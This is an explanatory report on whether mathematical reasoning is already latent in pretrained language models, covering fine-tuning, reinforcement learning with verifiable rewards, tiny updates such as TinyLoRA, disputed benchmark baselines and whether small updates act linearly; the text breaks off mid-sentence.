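# Is reasoning already latent in pretrained language models?

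## What does it mean to say that a model can already reason?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, picks one, appends it and repeats. Developers train such a program in stages, and the later stages can turn a model that does badly on school mathematics into one that does well. Researchers disagree about whether those later stages teach the model a new ability or bring out one it had already picked up from ordinary text. They mostly use "reasoning" narrowly, to mean solving problems that take several dependent steps and have an answer that a program can check.

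### One problem through each stage of training

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reprints a typical grade-school problem. Natalia sold clips to 48 of her friends in April and half as many clips in May. How many did she sell altogether? The solution takes two steps, 48 / 2 = 24 and 48 + 24 = 72.

In pretraining, a developer runs the model over text, often trillions of tokens from web pages, books and code. At each position, the training procedure compares the model's probabilities with the token that follows, then adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make that token more probable. The result is a base model. Given Natalia's problem, a base model continues it the way some document might, with a worked solution, a bare and possibly wrong number, or the next exercise on the worksheet.

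Everything after that is post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the next-token rule but applies it to chosen examples, each pairing a request x with a good answer y. Training minimises −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁), the negative log-probability of the answer's tokens, summed over the answer. For Natalia's problem, y might be the two steps above written out in words. Every token counts equally, so the "24" matters no more than the choice of "altogether" over "in total". SFT on many kinds of request is called instruction tuning, and it produces an instruction-tuned model, which answers the question instead of continuing the worksheet. In many experiments that compare a "base" model with a trained one, the "base" model is already instruction-tuned, so part of the teaching happened before the comparison began.

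In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes several answers of its own rather than copying one it is given. A program extracts the final number from each answer and awards 1 if it is 72 and 0 otherwise. A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then scores each attempt by subtracting the average reward of all the attempts at that problem and dividing by their standard deviation. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts reach 72. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the correct attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less so.

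The reward does not depend on the chain of thought, the intermediate steps that the model writes before its final answer, so a muddled chain that ends in 72 gets the same reward as a sound one. If all 16 attempts fail, none scores above the average, and training on that problem does not move the model towards a solution.

### Weights, activations and attention

The models discussed here are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Inside the stack, each token has an activation, a list of typically several thousand numbers that represents it. A weight matrix is a grid of numbers set during training. Multiplying an activation by this matrix gives a new list in which each entry is a weighted sum of the old entries. The activations change with the input text, while the weights stay the same.

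A layer first moves information between tokens, a step called attention. Three weight matrices turn each token's activation into a query, a key and a value. The layer multiplies the current token's query with the key of each token up to that point, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The larger the sum, the more of that token's value the layer mixes in. At the word "half" in Natalia's problem, the query might closely match the key of "48", so the layer would mix in some information about that quantity. A fourth matrix, the output matrix, transforms the mixture, and the layer adds the result to the token's activation. A small network then processes each token separately, usually with three more matrices (up, gate and down), for a total of seven per layer. Most of the small updates that researchers study apply to some or all of these matrices.

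### The problem sets

Three collections of math problems come up repeatedly in this report. Natalia's problem comes from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that each take two to eight calculations in a standard solution. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) published the set in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* because even the largest models of the time did poorly on it. MATH contains harder problems from secondary-school competitions, and experiments often use a subset of 500 called MATH500. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, has whole-number answers. There are 30 AIME problems a year, so one more or one fewer correct answer changes a single-attempt score by over three percentage points.

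### Three senses of "latent"

An ability is latent if a model does not normally show it but can be brought to show it. This definition covers at least three different claims.

One meaning is that the model, as it stands, sometimes writes a correct solution when sampled. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and the average of this over a set of problems is pass@k. A model that solves Natalia's problem once in 200 attempts on average has p = 0.005. A single attempt will almost always fail, but the model's pass@200 on that problem is 63%.

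Another claim is that the model solves such problems regularly after a small update, which changes only a few of its parameters or changes them only slightly. The weakest claim is that the model can already do each step separately, even if it doesn't combine them. For example, it answers 24 when asked for half of 48 and 72 when asked for 48 plus 24, but never chains the two steps when given the whole problem.

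One of these claims can be true of a model when another is false. A model that ends every word problem with a random whole number below 200 will answer 72 about once in 200 attempts. It would pass a sampling test that allowed enough attempts, although it cannot halve 48 and no small update is likely to make it solve new problems. A model that halves 48 correctly but always stops there would fail the same test. If a small update makes it go on to do the addition, its ability was latent both by a small update and by combining parts. If the update has no effect, only the claim about parts is true.

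*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) reports an example of that last case. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. F turns 48213 into 82134, and G turns that into 12134. The models performed each operation alone with near-perfect accuracy, but on 150 new problems that chained two to four operations, none produced a correct solution in 64 attempts per problem. Qu then gave all three the same reinforcement learning. Two stayed at zero, while the third, Gemma-3-1B, rose to 48% on single attempts. Gemma probably improved because it already had some correct solutions to reward. According to the training logs, it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning began. The models had only one to two billion parameters and the task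 was artificial, but the results show that a model can know every step and still rarely or never solve problems that combine them.

The claim that training creates the ability is just as testable. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, propose counting an ability as new if the model fails a problem in all 128 attempts before training and solves it in at least one of eight afterwards. They trained models on single operations in invented algebraic systems and tested them on chains of two to five. Of the problems that the models had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% met this criterion. They explain that a moderate gain on every step looks like a new ability on the whole problem because the steps' success probabilities multiply. If each step succeeds with probability 0.3 and the steps are independent, a five-step chain succeeds with probability 0.3⁵, or about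 0.0024. Raising each step's probability to 0.7 raises the chain's to 0.7⁵, or about 0.17.

The same arithmetic weakens the test, though. A model with success probability 0.0024 will fail all 128 attempts about 73% of the time, but would almost certainly find a solution in 2,000 attempts. Someone with a larger sampling budget could therefore count as latent by sampling what Wang and colleagues count as a new capability, and the model in their example can already do each step before training. (At least five of their six "base" models are instruction-tuned.) So part of the disagreement is over where to draw the line between latent and new capabilities. A stricter version of the creation claim would require the model to fail at one of the steps before training, even in isolation, and succeed at it afterwards.

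### How the dispute arose

Much of the modern argument starts from a prompting technique. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight solved problems, with their intermediate steps written out, before the question they wanted answered. They changed no weights. With this prompt, PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, reached the best accuracy on GSM8K to that date, ahead of a fine-tuned GPT-3 that used a separate verifier to pick its best answers. Writing out intermediate work was a slightly older idea; *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) mentions the "scratchpads" that Nye and colleagues had used in both prompts and fine-tuning. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes how the instruction "Let's think step by step" can produce a chain of thought without any worked examples.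 If a sentence can do that, some of the ability must already be in the weights, at least in large models. Wei and colleagues saw it emerge only at sufficient size.

A year later, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) stated the idea in general form in *LIMA*. They fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion parameters on just 1,000 examples, 750 from online forums and similar sites and 250 written by hand. On 300 test prompts, human judges rated the model's response as good as or better than that of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, in 43% of cases. From this they argued for the "superficial alignment hypothesis": "A model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and alignment, the training that makes a model a useful assistant, teaches it which formats to use. The evidence is weaker for reasoning than for conversation, because the judges chose which responses they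 preferred to prompts about things like trip itineraries and alternate history, and those preferences are little help in judging whether a model can complete a five-step calculation without a mistake.

The hypothesis also had no agreed meaning. Critics took it to predict that a few examples would bring a model to its ceiling, and then showed that performance on many tasks keeps rising with more training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) restates the hypothesis in terms of the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score when it has free use of the model's weights. The program might contain a compressed prompt, some training examples or a set of changed weights. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so any program that works gives only an upper bound, but the bounds are very low. A program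 of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, brings the base model Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8K. Without adaptation, the three base models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues compared Olmo3-7B at different stages of training. With the randomly initialised model, the best GSM8K score they could reach by any method was 1.1%. With the pretrained model it was 67.6%, but reaching it took a program of about five million bits. After post-training, programs longer than about ten thousand bits hardly improved the score. So pretraining made a good score possible, and post-training shortened the program needed to reach one. However, the post-training data included GSM8K's training problems, which could account for part of the reduction in length.

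Reinforcement learning then moved to the centre of the argument with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, took a base model of 671 billion parameters and skipped SFT altogether. The reward had two parts, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning between the required tags. Over 10,400 training steps, average single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024 went from 15.6% to 77.9%. The chains of thought grew steadily longer, and the model began to check its work and try alternatives; at one point in training the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent. (DeepSeek-R1 proper is a later model whose training alternates SFT with reinforcement learning, so it makes a less clean case.)

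Guo and colleagues concluded that pretrained models have substantial potential for complex reasoning. But they report in their appendix that the pretraining text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, from which they infer that the base model had seen many reasoning traces. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero therefore shows that long chains of thought can appear without fine-tuning examples to imitate, but not that they can appear without examples in pretraining. Its average scores also don't show whether the base model could already occasionally solve the problems that R1-Zero solved by the end of training. Testing that requires many samples from the base model.

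Later findings support both sides of the argument. Very little training can be enough. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) raised a seven-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91% by training only 13 parameters. But reasoning data still helps. Gandhi and colleagues, whose work Qu summarises, found that further pretraining on text rich in habits such as verification and backtracking could enable a model that otherwise stalled under reinforcement learning to keep improving.

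## How small can an update be and still improve reasoning?

The 13 parameters that Morris and colleagues trained are new numbers, separate from the model's own weights. Each one scales a fixed pattern of change across many weight matrices, and together they shift nearly every weight in the model's layers a little. The method, TinyLoRA, builds on LoRA and LoRA-XS.

### From millions of trained numbers to one

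Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every entry of a weight matrix W. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + AB

Training changes only A and B. If W has d rows and k columns, then A has d rows and r columns, and B has r rows and k columns. The rank r is the number of independent directions in which the update can change the matrix's output. At rank 1, A is a single column and B is a single row. Multiplying B by the incoming activation gives one number, and the update adds A times that number to the matrix's output.

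Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, represents each token with 3,584 numbers. For a square matrix that wide, rank-1 LoRA trains 7,168 numbers instead of 12.8 million. But the model has 28 layers with seven matrices each, 196 in all, and some of them are much larger. Since 1 is the lowest possible rank, using LoRA on all 196 means training at least about 2.5 million numbers.

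LoRA-XS trains fewer numbers by reusing directions that W already contains. Any matrix is a sum of terms, each of which pairs an input direction with an output direction. The more an activation points along the input direction, the more of the output direction the term adds to the result. A standard procedure, the singular value decomposition, finds these terms and ranks them by strength. LoRA-XS takes the r strongest, puts their output directions in U, their strengths in Σ and their input directions in V, and trains only a small r × r matrix R:

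W′ = W + UΣRVᵀ

The diagonal entries of R strengthen or weaken existing pairings of input and output directions. The other entries create new pairings, such as one between the second input direction and the first output direction. R has r² entries however wide the model is, so at rank 1 LoRA-XS trains one number per matrix, or 196 in total for Qwen2.5-7B.

TinyLoRA replaces R with a weighted sum of random matrices that stay fixed throughout training:

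W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … )Vᵀ

Training changes only the coefficients v₁, v₂ and so on. Suppose r = 2, as in Morris and colleagues' main experiments, and there is a single coefficient v. If the random matrix P has rows (0.4, −1.1) and (0.7, 0.2) and training sets v to 0.05, the top row of R is (0.02, −0.055). The 0.02 makes the strongest pairing in W 2% stronger, and the −0.055 makes an input along the second direction subtract slightly from the output along the first. Changing v can only scale all four entries of R together or reverse their signs.

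The last saving comes from using the same coefficient for several matrices. Each matrix has its own U, Σ and V, so the same number affects each one differently. If all 196 matrices share a coefficient, the whole update is one number. Morris and colleagues do not state the grouping behind their best-known result, but one number for every 16 matrices gives 13 groups (196 / 16 = 12.25, rounded up). The same rule gives the 16 parameters they report for a three-billion-parameter model with 252 matrices. At two bytes each, 13 numbers take 26 bytes.

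With so few numbers to train, sharing a coefficient among matrices at similar depth worked better than sharing it among matrices of the same type, such as all the query matrices. Raising r above 2 made results worse, possibly because the extra fixed directions make a good coefficient harder to find.

### Thirteen numbers on school mathematics

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 7,500 GSM8K problems. They made three passes through the set, with four attempts per problem, and rewarded answers that exactly matched the reference. The best learning rate (the size of each training step) depends on the size of the update, so they tried seven rates for each update size, averaged each rate's results over three random seeds and kept the best.

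Training 13 numbers raised the model's score from 76% to 91%. Training just one added about four points, and training 120 raised the score to 95%, as high as the model got with 10,000. SFT on worked solutions reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120, and it worked best with a million or more.

A second set of runs used 8,523 harder problems for training and six benchmarks for testing: GSM8K, MATH500, AIME 2024, the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), Minerva Math and OlympiadBench. The average score was 40.3 without training, 50.1 with 13 trained numbers, 53.2 with 196, and 55.2 with full fine-tuning of all 7.6 billion parameters. Training 13 numbers therefore gained 9.8 points, or 66% of the 14.9 points gained by full fine-tuning, and training 196 gained 12.9, or 87%. However, the two smallest tests, AIME and the 40-problem AMC set, account for 6.2 of the 9.8 points.

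### Why reinforcement learning might need less capacity

Morris and colleagues explain the difference between GRPO and SFT by how much information a model has to absorb. In SFT, it has to absorb the whole of each solution it is given. The information in a solution is the number of bits needed to encode it using the model's own probabilities. If the model gives each token of a 100-token solution a probability of one half, the solution contains 100 bits. Most of those bits concern the wording, which SFT weights as heavily as the calculation.

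In reinforcement learning, the model writes the training text itself, so the only new information is the reward. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit, so four attempts at a problem provide at most four bits. The reward also separates useful features from useless ones. Suppose some of the model's attempts at Natalia's problem end with "altogether" and others with "in total". Both wordings are rewarded about equally often, so their effects on the update cancel out over many attempts. Attempts that halve 48 correctly are rewarded more often, so the effect of correct halving adds up. An update of only 13 numbers can then use all of them to raise the score.

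This argument depends mostly on its second half. Three passes over 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each problem per pass, produce 90,000 rewards, which carry up to 90,000 bits. The update's 13 two-byte numbers hold 208 bits. The rewards contain less information than the worked solutions, but still far more than the update can store.

The comparison also changes both the training method and the source of the solutions. The SFT runs used solutions that the model had not written, while GRPO used the model's own attempts. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that SFT might behave differently on the model's own outputs, but they do not report a run that fine-tuned on the model's own correct answers. Such a run would help separate the effect of the reward from that of unfamiliar text.

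### How good was the model before training?

The paper reports Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's GSM8K score before training as 76% in the text but 88.2% in the table of six benchmarks. Training 13 parameters raised the score by about 15 points from the lower baseline (to 91%), or by 3.6 points from the higher one (to 91.8%, in the run on harder problems).

A later study, *How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026), suggests that even the higher figure is too low. Kulkarni and colleagues tested both the base model and the instruction-tuned one, and the table below shows their scores beside those of Morris and colleagues. The average in each of the two Kulkarni rows is the simple mean of that row's six scores.

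| Qwen2.5-7B | Scores from | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Minerva | Olympiad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, labelled "Instruct" | Morris and colleagues | 88.2 | 64.6 | 3.3 | 30.0 | 25.7 | 30.1 | 40.3 |
| Untrained base model | Kulkarni and colleagues | 88.0 | 64.0 | 0.0 | 30.0 | 32.7 | 28.6 | 40.6 |
| Untrained Instruct | Kulkarni and colleagues | 91.7 | 75.4 | 13.3 | 50.0 | 41.2 | 36.8 | 51.4 |
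| Instruct, 13 trained numbers | Morris and colleagues | 91.8 | 74.6 | 16.0 | 54.5 | 27.1 | 36.3 | 50.1 |
| Instruct, 196 trained numbers | Morris and colleagues | 92.2 | 76.6 | 16.7 | 57.5 | 37.1 | 38.8 | 53.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | Morris and colleagues | 91.7 | 78.2 | 20.0 | 62.5 | 38.6 | 40.4 | 55.2 |

The first row closely resembles the second and is very different from the third. Morris and colleagues did not measure the first row but took it, along with the fully fine-tuned row, from *SimpleRL-Zoo*, by Zeng and colleagues, which according to its title is a study of base models. The most likely explanation is that the row labelled "Instruct" holds the base model's scores. If so, most of the 9.8-point gain that appeared to come from training 13 parameters came from Alibaba's post-training. Kulkarni and colleagues measured an average of 51.4 for the instruction-tuned model with no added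 parameters. The scores are not strictly comparable, because Kulkarni and colleagues used their own test set-up and cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, but a difference in set-up would hardly make one model match another so closely on five of six tests.

The 76% in the text is lower than either model's score in the table, so it must have another cause. Morris and colleagues' experiments on the three-billion-parameter model show a similar mismatch, because with 100 trained numbers it averaged 74% on GSM8K, below the table's 76.0% for the same model before training. Something in the GSM8K set-up, perhaps the prompt or the exact-match grading, seems to have lowered scores, and part of the 15-point gain may have come from adapting to it.

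Kulkarni and colleagues also trained the instruction-tuned model with GRPO, adjusting only 16 numbers. Its accuracy rose by 0.1 points on both GSM8K (from 90.9%) and MATH500 (from 72.1%). These starting scores are slightly lower than those in the table because they average over randomly sampled answers. This was not an exact replication, because all 196 matrices shared the same coefficients, a formula set the learning rate, and the training problems came from MATH instead of GSM8K. But no method they tried improved the model much, and even LoRA gained only 2.9 points on MATH500.

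The evidence for small updates is better on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a variant with extra mathematical training but no instruction tuning. The two studies report similar untrained scores for it, with six-test averages of 37.2 and 38.1, so the comparison is between a model and an updated version of itself. Full fine-tuning raised the average by 22.3 points. Morris and colleagues got 70% of that gain (15.6 points) by training 392 numbers, which fit in 784 bytes, but only 29% (6.5 points) by training 196. Kulkarni and colleagues got a similar result with 256 numbers, gaining 21.7 points on MATH500, compared with 30.4 for LoRA. Training a few hundred numbers can therefore make a large difference to this model's scores, but the evidence that training 13 can do so is much weaker.

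### Finding four good numbers by trial and error

Training so few numbers does not require gradients, the calculations that normally determine how to adjust each weight. Kulkarni and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation, an organised form of trial and error. They picked values for the trained numbers, ran the adapted model once on each of 256 training problems, and counted the correct answers. They then used a statistical model to estimate, from all the counts so far, how well untried values would do, and used those estimates to choose the next values to test.

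On the base model Qwen2.5-7B, this search raised MATH500 accuracy by 10.3 points with four numbers, while GRPO raised it by 6.9 points with the same four. GRPO with 256 numbers gained 16.9 points, and LoRA with 81 million gained 28.5. Kulkarni and colleagues repeated the four-number search eight times with new random matrices each time. The standard error of the average gain was only 0.5 points, so it hardly mattered which random patterns of change the four numbers controlled.

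An improvement that is available in almost any random pattern is probably something simple, and the smallest updates may mostly have made the model's choice of tokens less random. These scores come from sampling at temperature 1, where the model picks each token at random in proportion to its probability. The base model scores 43.5% on MATH500 this way, but 64.0% with greedy decoding, where it always takes the most probable token. Training four numbers raises the sampled score to 53.8%, and training 256 raises it to 60.4%, both still below the base model's greedy score. Only LoRA exceeds that score, at 72.0%. When Kulkarni and colleagues searched for the four numbers that maximised greedy accuracy, the model gained 2.4 points on MATH500 and lost 1.4 on GSM8K, which fits this explanation.

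Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller model, is a clearer example of a large gain with a simple cause. Tuning two numbers by Bayesian optimisation raised its greedy GSM8K score by 27.3 points, from 41.5%. Many of the untrained model's answers ended in a loop of repeated text, and part of the gain came from stopping these loops, which does not necessarily make the model better at mathematics.

### Differences between model families

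Nearly all the striking results come from Qwen models. Morris and colleagues found that Llama, Meta's family of open models, needed about ten times as many trained numbers to reach the same performance. Llama barely improved with fewer than five numbers and needed about 500 to reach 85% on GSM8K. At 100 numbers, the three-billion-parameter Llama scored 60%, while the Qwen model of the same size scored 74%. Morris and colleagues suggest that the gap comes from differences in architecture or pretraining, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems before.

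Kulkarni and colleagues found an even sharper divide between models. When they trained up to four numbers, the scores of Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B on GSM8K and MATH500 changed by at most 1.9 points. One likely reason is a shortage of useful rewards. Early in training, 42% of Qwen2.5-7B's attempts at the training problems were correct, compared with 3% of Llama's. In 90% of Llama's groups of four attempts, all four earned the same reward, almost always zero, which provides no training signal for GRPO.

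That cannot be the full explanation, because LoRA at rank 32 raised greedy accuracy on GSM8K by 18.9 points for Llama and 19.4 for Mistral under the same training. The rewards were therefore enough to train an update with tens of millions of parameters. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that these models have a useful direction of change, but that TinyLoRA's few random patterns do not include it. The failure of a tiny update is therefore weak evidence that a slightly larger one would also fail.

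### Why larger models need smaller updates

Within the Qwen family, larger models needed fewer trained parameters to come within 5% of their full fine-tuning performance, in absolute number as well as in share of the model's parameters. Morris and colleagues speculate that models with trillions of parameters might need only a handful for many tasks. Their explanation is that a large model already has the knowledge to solve the problems, and training only needs to change its style, for instance by making its answers longer.

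*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports the same trend for the amount of training data. Fine-tuning on 29 chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1 gave the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct much of the reasoning performance of larger training runs. The 7-billion and 1.5-billion versions gained little or got worse at solving problems, even though they became better at predicting held-out reasoning text. A rank-1 LoRA also produced large gains at 32 billion parameters, which suggests that the large model's advantage did not come simply from having more weights to train.

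The pattern is similar when training only deletes weights. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Reasoning and Adaptation* describes a method that sets fewer than 0.05% of a model's weights to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The method learns which weights to delete from each layer's gate matrix. With GRPO, the gap between this method and full fine-tuning shrank steadily as models grew from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and the two matched at the largest sizes.

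Deletion leaves more than 99.95% of the weights unchanged, while TinyLoRA shifts nearly all of them. But deletion's update takes more space to store. For a model with eight billion weights at two bytes each, the list of deleted weights takes up megabytes, which is several thousand times smaller than the full model but far larger than TinyLoRA's 26 bytes.

### Rank-1 updates and imitation

Even if SFT needs more capacity than reinforcement learning, a rank-1 LoRA on a large model should provide enough. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained a rank-1 LoRA for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1. They adapted all seven matrices in each of the 64 layers, and the update had just under ten million parameters, less than 0.03% of the model's total.

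The rank-1 update raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 23.3% to 50.0%. Full fine-tuning on the same data reached 60.0%, so the rank-1 update recovered 73% of the gain. On MATH500, it raised accuracy from 83.4% to 91.0%, compared with 92.2% for full fine-tuning, and recovered 86% of the gain. Recovery was highest, at 90%, on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Accuracy there rose from 49.0% to 58.1%, two questions short of full fine-tuning. Few such results come from outside mathematics, the only subject Morris and colleagues tested. But training on only 1,000 examples also limits what full fine-tuning can learn. Ward and colleagues caution that training on more data may produce changes that their models lack, and a rank-1 update might not be able to match those changes.

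Rank 1 also appears to be enough for reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues cite *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, for the finding that LoRA can match full fine-tuning even at rank 1. The smallest update in that work had about three million parameters, so Morris and colleagues set out to test smaller ones.

Some cheap successes depend on what the starting model has already learned. In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) applied LoRA with reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on chains of thought from a stronger one. Their best version scored 43.3% on AIME 2024 (13 of 30 problems, with one attempt at each), up from 23.3% (seven problems). Another group's model, trained from the same starting point but with all its parameters updated, also scored 43.3% when they tested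 it. They suggest that LoRA quickly adapts the model to the format of reasoning that earns rewards and leaves most of its knowledge unchanged. They put the cost of training and testing their best version at nine dollars, but that excludes DeepSeek's earlier and more expensive work of teaching the small model to write long chains of thought.

### When rank 8 was not enough

In *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti (2026) trained five models of up to 1.5 billion parameters with LoRA and GRPO, using one GPU for at most 24 hours per run. Some runs made fewer than 300 gradient updates. The smallest updates, at rank 8, barely improved the models. At rank 256, rewards rose steadily for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and DeepScaleR-1.5B, which had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning, and both models did better on MATH500.

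On competition problems, only DeepScaleR clearly improved, from 28.9% to 40.0% on AIME 2024 and from 58.8% to 79.2% on AMC 2023. Khan and colleagues suggest that it learned to be more concise, so the gain may not reflect better reasoning. Its answers averaged about 3,150 tokens before training, close to the limit of 3,584, and an answer that reaches the limit before giving a result counts as wrong. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct stayed at 2.5% on AIME 2024. Rank 256 harmed two other models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen3-0.6B, whose accuracy on MATH500 collapsed during training.

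Khan and colleagues conclude from the failure of rank 8 that low-rank updates cannot capture what a model learns from reinforcement learning. But even on a model this small, rank-8 LoRA trains at least a million numbers, tens of thousands of times as many as the smallest updates that worked elsewhere. Smaller models need larger updates, so model size may be part of the reason rank 8 failed. It is probably not the whole reason, because Kulkarni and colleagues trained 16 numbers on the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B and raised its sampled accuracy on GSM8K from 22.6% to 28.8%. The short training time, or a learning rate that suited rank 256 better than rank 8, could explain the failure just as well as a lack of capacity.

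## Is the effect of a tiny update close to linear?

In a spring 2026 thread on the discussion site Hacker News about Morris and colleagues' paper, one commenter, who admitted to not having read the paper, argued that such a low-dimensional update must change the key and value calculation almost linearly, and that reasoning must therefore be latent in the model. The idea is reasonable, because linear operations can only scale things and add them up. If the update does only that, the model must already have been able to do the rest.

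The argument infers that a tiny update has a nearly linear effect because it consists of few numbers, and then that reasoning was already latent because the effect is nearly linear. Neither inference works as stated, partly because "linear" can mean at least four things here. A layer's output can be linear in its input. The model's output can be linear in the size of the update, so that doubling the update doubles its effect. The weights can move in a straight line during training. People also sometimes call an update linear when it adds the same vector to the activations for every input.

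### Linear in the input

A function f is linear if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) and f(cx) = c·f(x) for any number c. Multiplication by a matrix is always linear. If a model computes a key as Wx, the key is therefore linear in the activation x. After training, the model computes the key as (W + ΔW)x, which is also linear in x. This is true whether ΔW has rank 1 or changes every weight independently, so we can't use this kind of linearity to tell whether an update is small.

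With b for the column and aᵀ for the row of a rank-1 update, the updated matrix gives

(W + baᵀ)x = Wx + b(a·x)

where a·x is the sum of the products of matching entries. If a is (1, −2, 0), an activation of (3, 1, 5) gives a·x = 1, and the layer adds b once. An activation of (0, 1, 5) gives −2, so the layer subtracts b twice, and (2, 1, 5) gives 0, so nothing changes. The direction is fixed but the amount depends on the input. A steering vector, by contrast, is the same for every input, and a rank-1 update imitates one only if a·x happens to be about the same for every token.

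The number of parameters TinyLoRA trains, 13, is separate from the rank of its update. Morris and colleagues gave each of Qwen2.5-7B's 196 matrices its own update of rank at most 2. Together, these updates allow up to 392 output directions, whose strengths all depend on the same 13 parameters. Only 56 of the matrices compute keys or values.

### Linear in the size of the update

Suppose training adjusts a single number v, which scales a fixed change D to the weights. A key in the first layer is (W + vD)x = Wx + vDx, where W is the original weight matrix and x is the layer's input. Nothing earlier in the model has changed, so x does not depend on v, and the key is exactly linear in v however large v becomes. The commenter's claim is therefore true of the first layer's keys and values.

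It fails further up, where x also depends on v. Even two matrices in a row, with nothing between them, produce a squared term:

(W₂ + vD₂)(W₁ + vD₁)x = W₂W₁x + v(D₂W₁ + W₂D₁)x + v²D₂D₁x

Training fewer parameters limits how many ways the model can change, but each parameter's effect can still be nonlinear. The squared term is negligible only if v is small.

Attention is also nonlinear. A layer uses the softmax function to turn its query–key products, or scores, into weights that add up to 1. With two tokens whose scores are s₁ and s₂, the weight on the first is e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂). If the scores are equal, each token gets a weight of 0.5, and the slope of a token's weight with respect to its own score is 0.25. A linear estimate therefore predicts that raising one score by some amount will raise that token's weight by a quarter of that amount.

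| Added to one score | Linear estimate of its weight | Actual weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.98 |

The estimate is excellent for a small push and impossible for a large one, since no weight can exceed 1.

Morris and colleagues do not report how large TinyLoRA's 13 trained numbers became, but their training settings allow a rough upper limit. Kulkarni and colleagues note that Adam, a common rule for turning gradients into weight changes, moves each TinyLoRA coefficient by about the learning rate at every step. The highest rate that Morris and colleagues tried was 0.0002, and three passes over 7,500 problems in batches of 64 take about 350 steps. If they also used Adam, no coefficient could have moved much beyond 0.07. With random entries of around 1, that would change the strongest pairings in a matrix by something like 7%. This is a modest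 change to one matrix, but the changes accumulate over 196 matrices. Halving and doubling the trained numbers would directly test whether the model's log-probabilities shift in proportion, but Morris and colleagues do not report doing this.

Even if every token's log-probability shifted in proportion to the size of the update, the probability of a whole answer would not. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so raising each by 0.05 over 100 tokens adds 5 to the sum and makes the answer about 148 times as probable.

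### Linear over training time

The most detailed measurements of linearity come from ordinary RLVR runs that train all the weights. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. They fitted a straight line to each weight's value against the training step and calculated R², the share of the weight's variation that the line accounts for, which is 1 for a perfect fit.

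In each of 12 RLVR runs, between 70% and 82% of the weights had an R² above 0.7, and the median R² ranged from 0.73 to 0.87. In an SFT run, the median was 0.43. A weight that took random steps up and down would have an R² of about 0.44 on average, so the RLVR weights look clearly straighter than random wandering, but the SFT weights do not. The SFT run also used a different model and data from the main RLVR runs, and its learning rate of 0.001 was a thousand times higher than in most of them, which may explain some of the gap.

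Wang and colleagues also measured the models' outputs. They had the starting model write 64 answers to each AIME 2024 problem, fed the same answers to every checkpoint, and recorded the log-probability of each token. These log-probabilities also changed nearly linearly, with median R² values between 0.73 and 0.84. "Wait" and "but" became steadily more probable, while many tokens inside calculations hardly changed. This suggests that training mostly changed how the model organised its reasoning, not its arithmetic. But the starting model wrote all the answers, so the measurement cannot show what happened to solutions it would never have written. Nine of the 12 runs also started from models other developers had already trained on long chains of thought, which makes them poor evidence about base models.

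A further measurement comes closer to the commenter's point. If a layer's weights and its input both change steadily with the training step t, its output is

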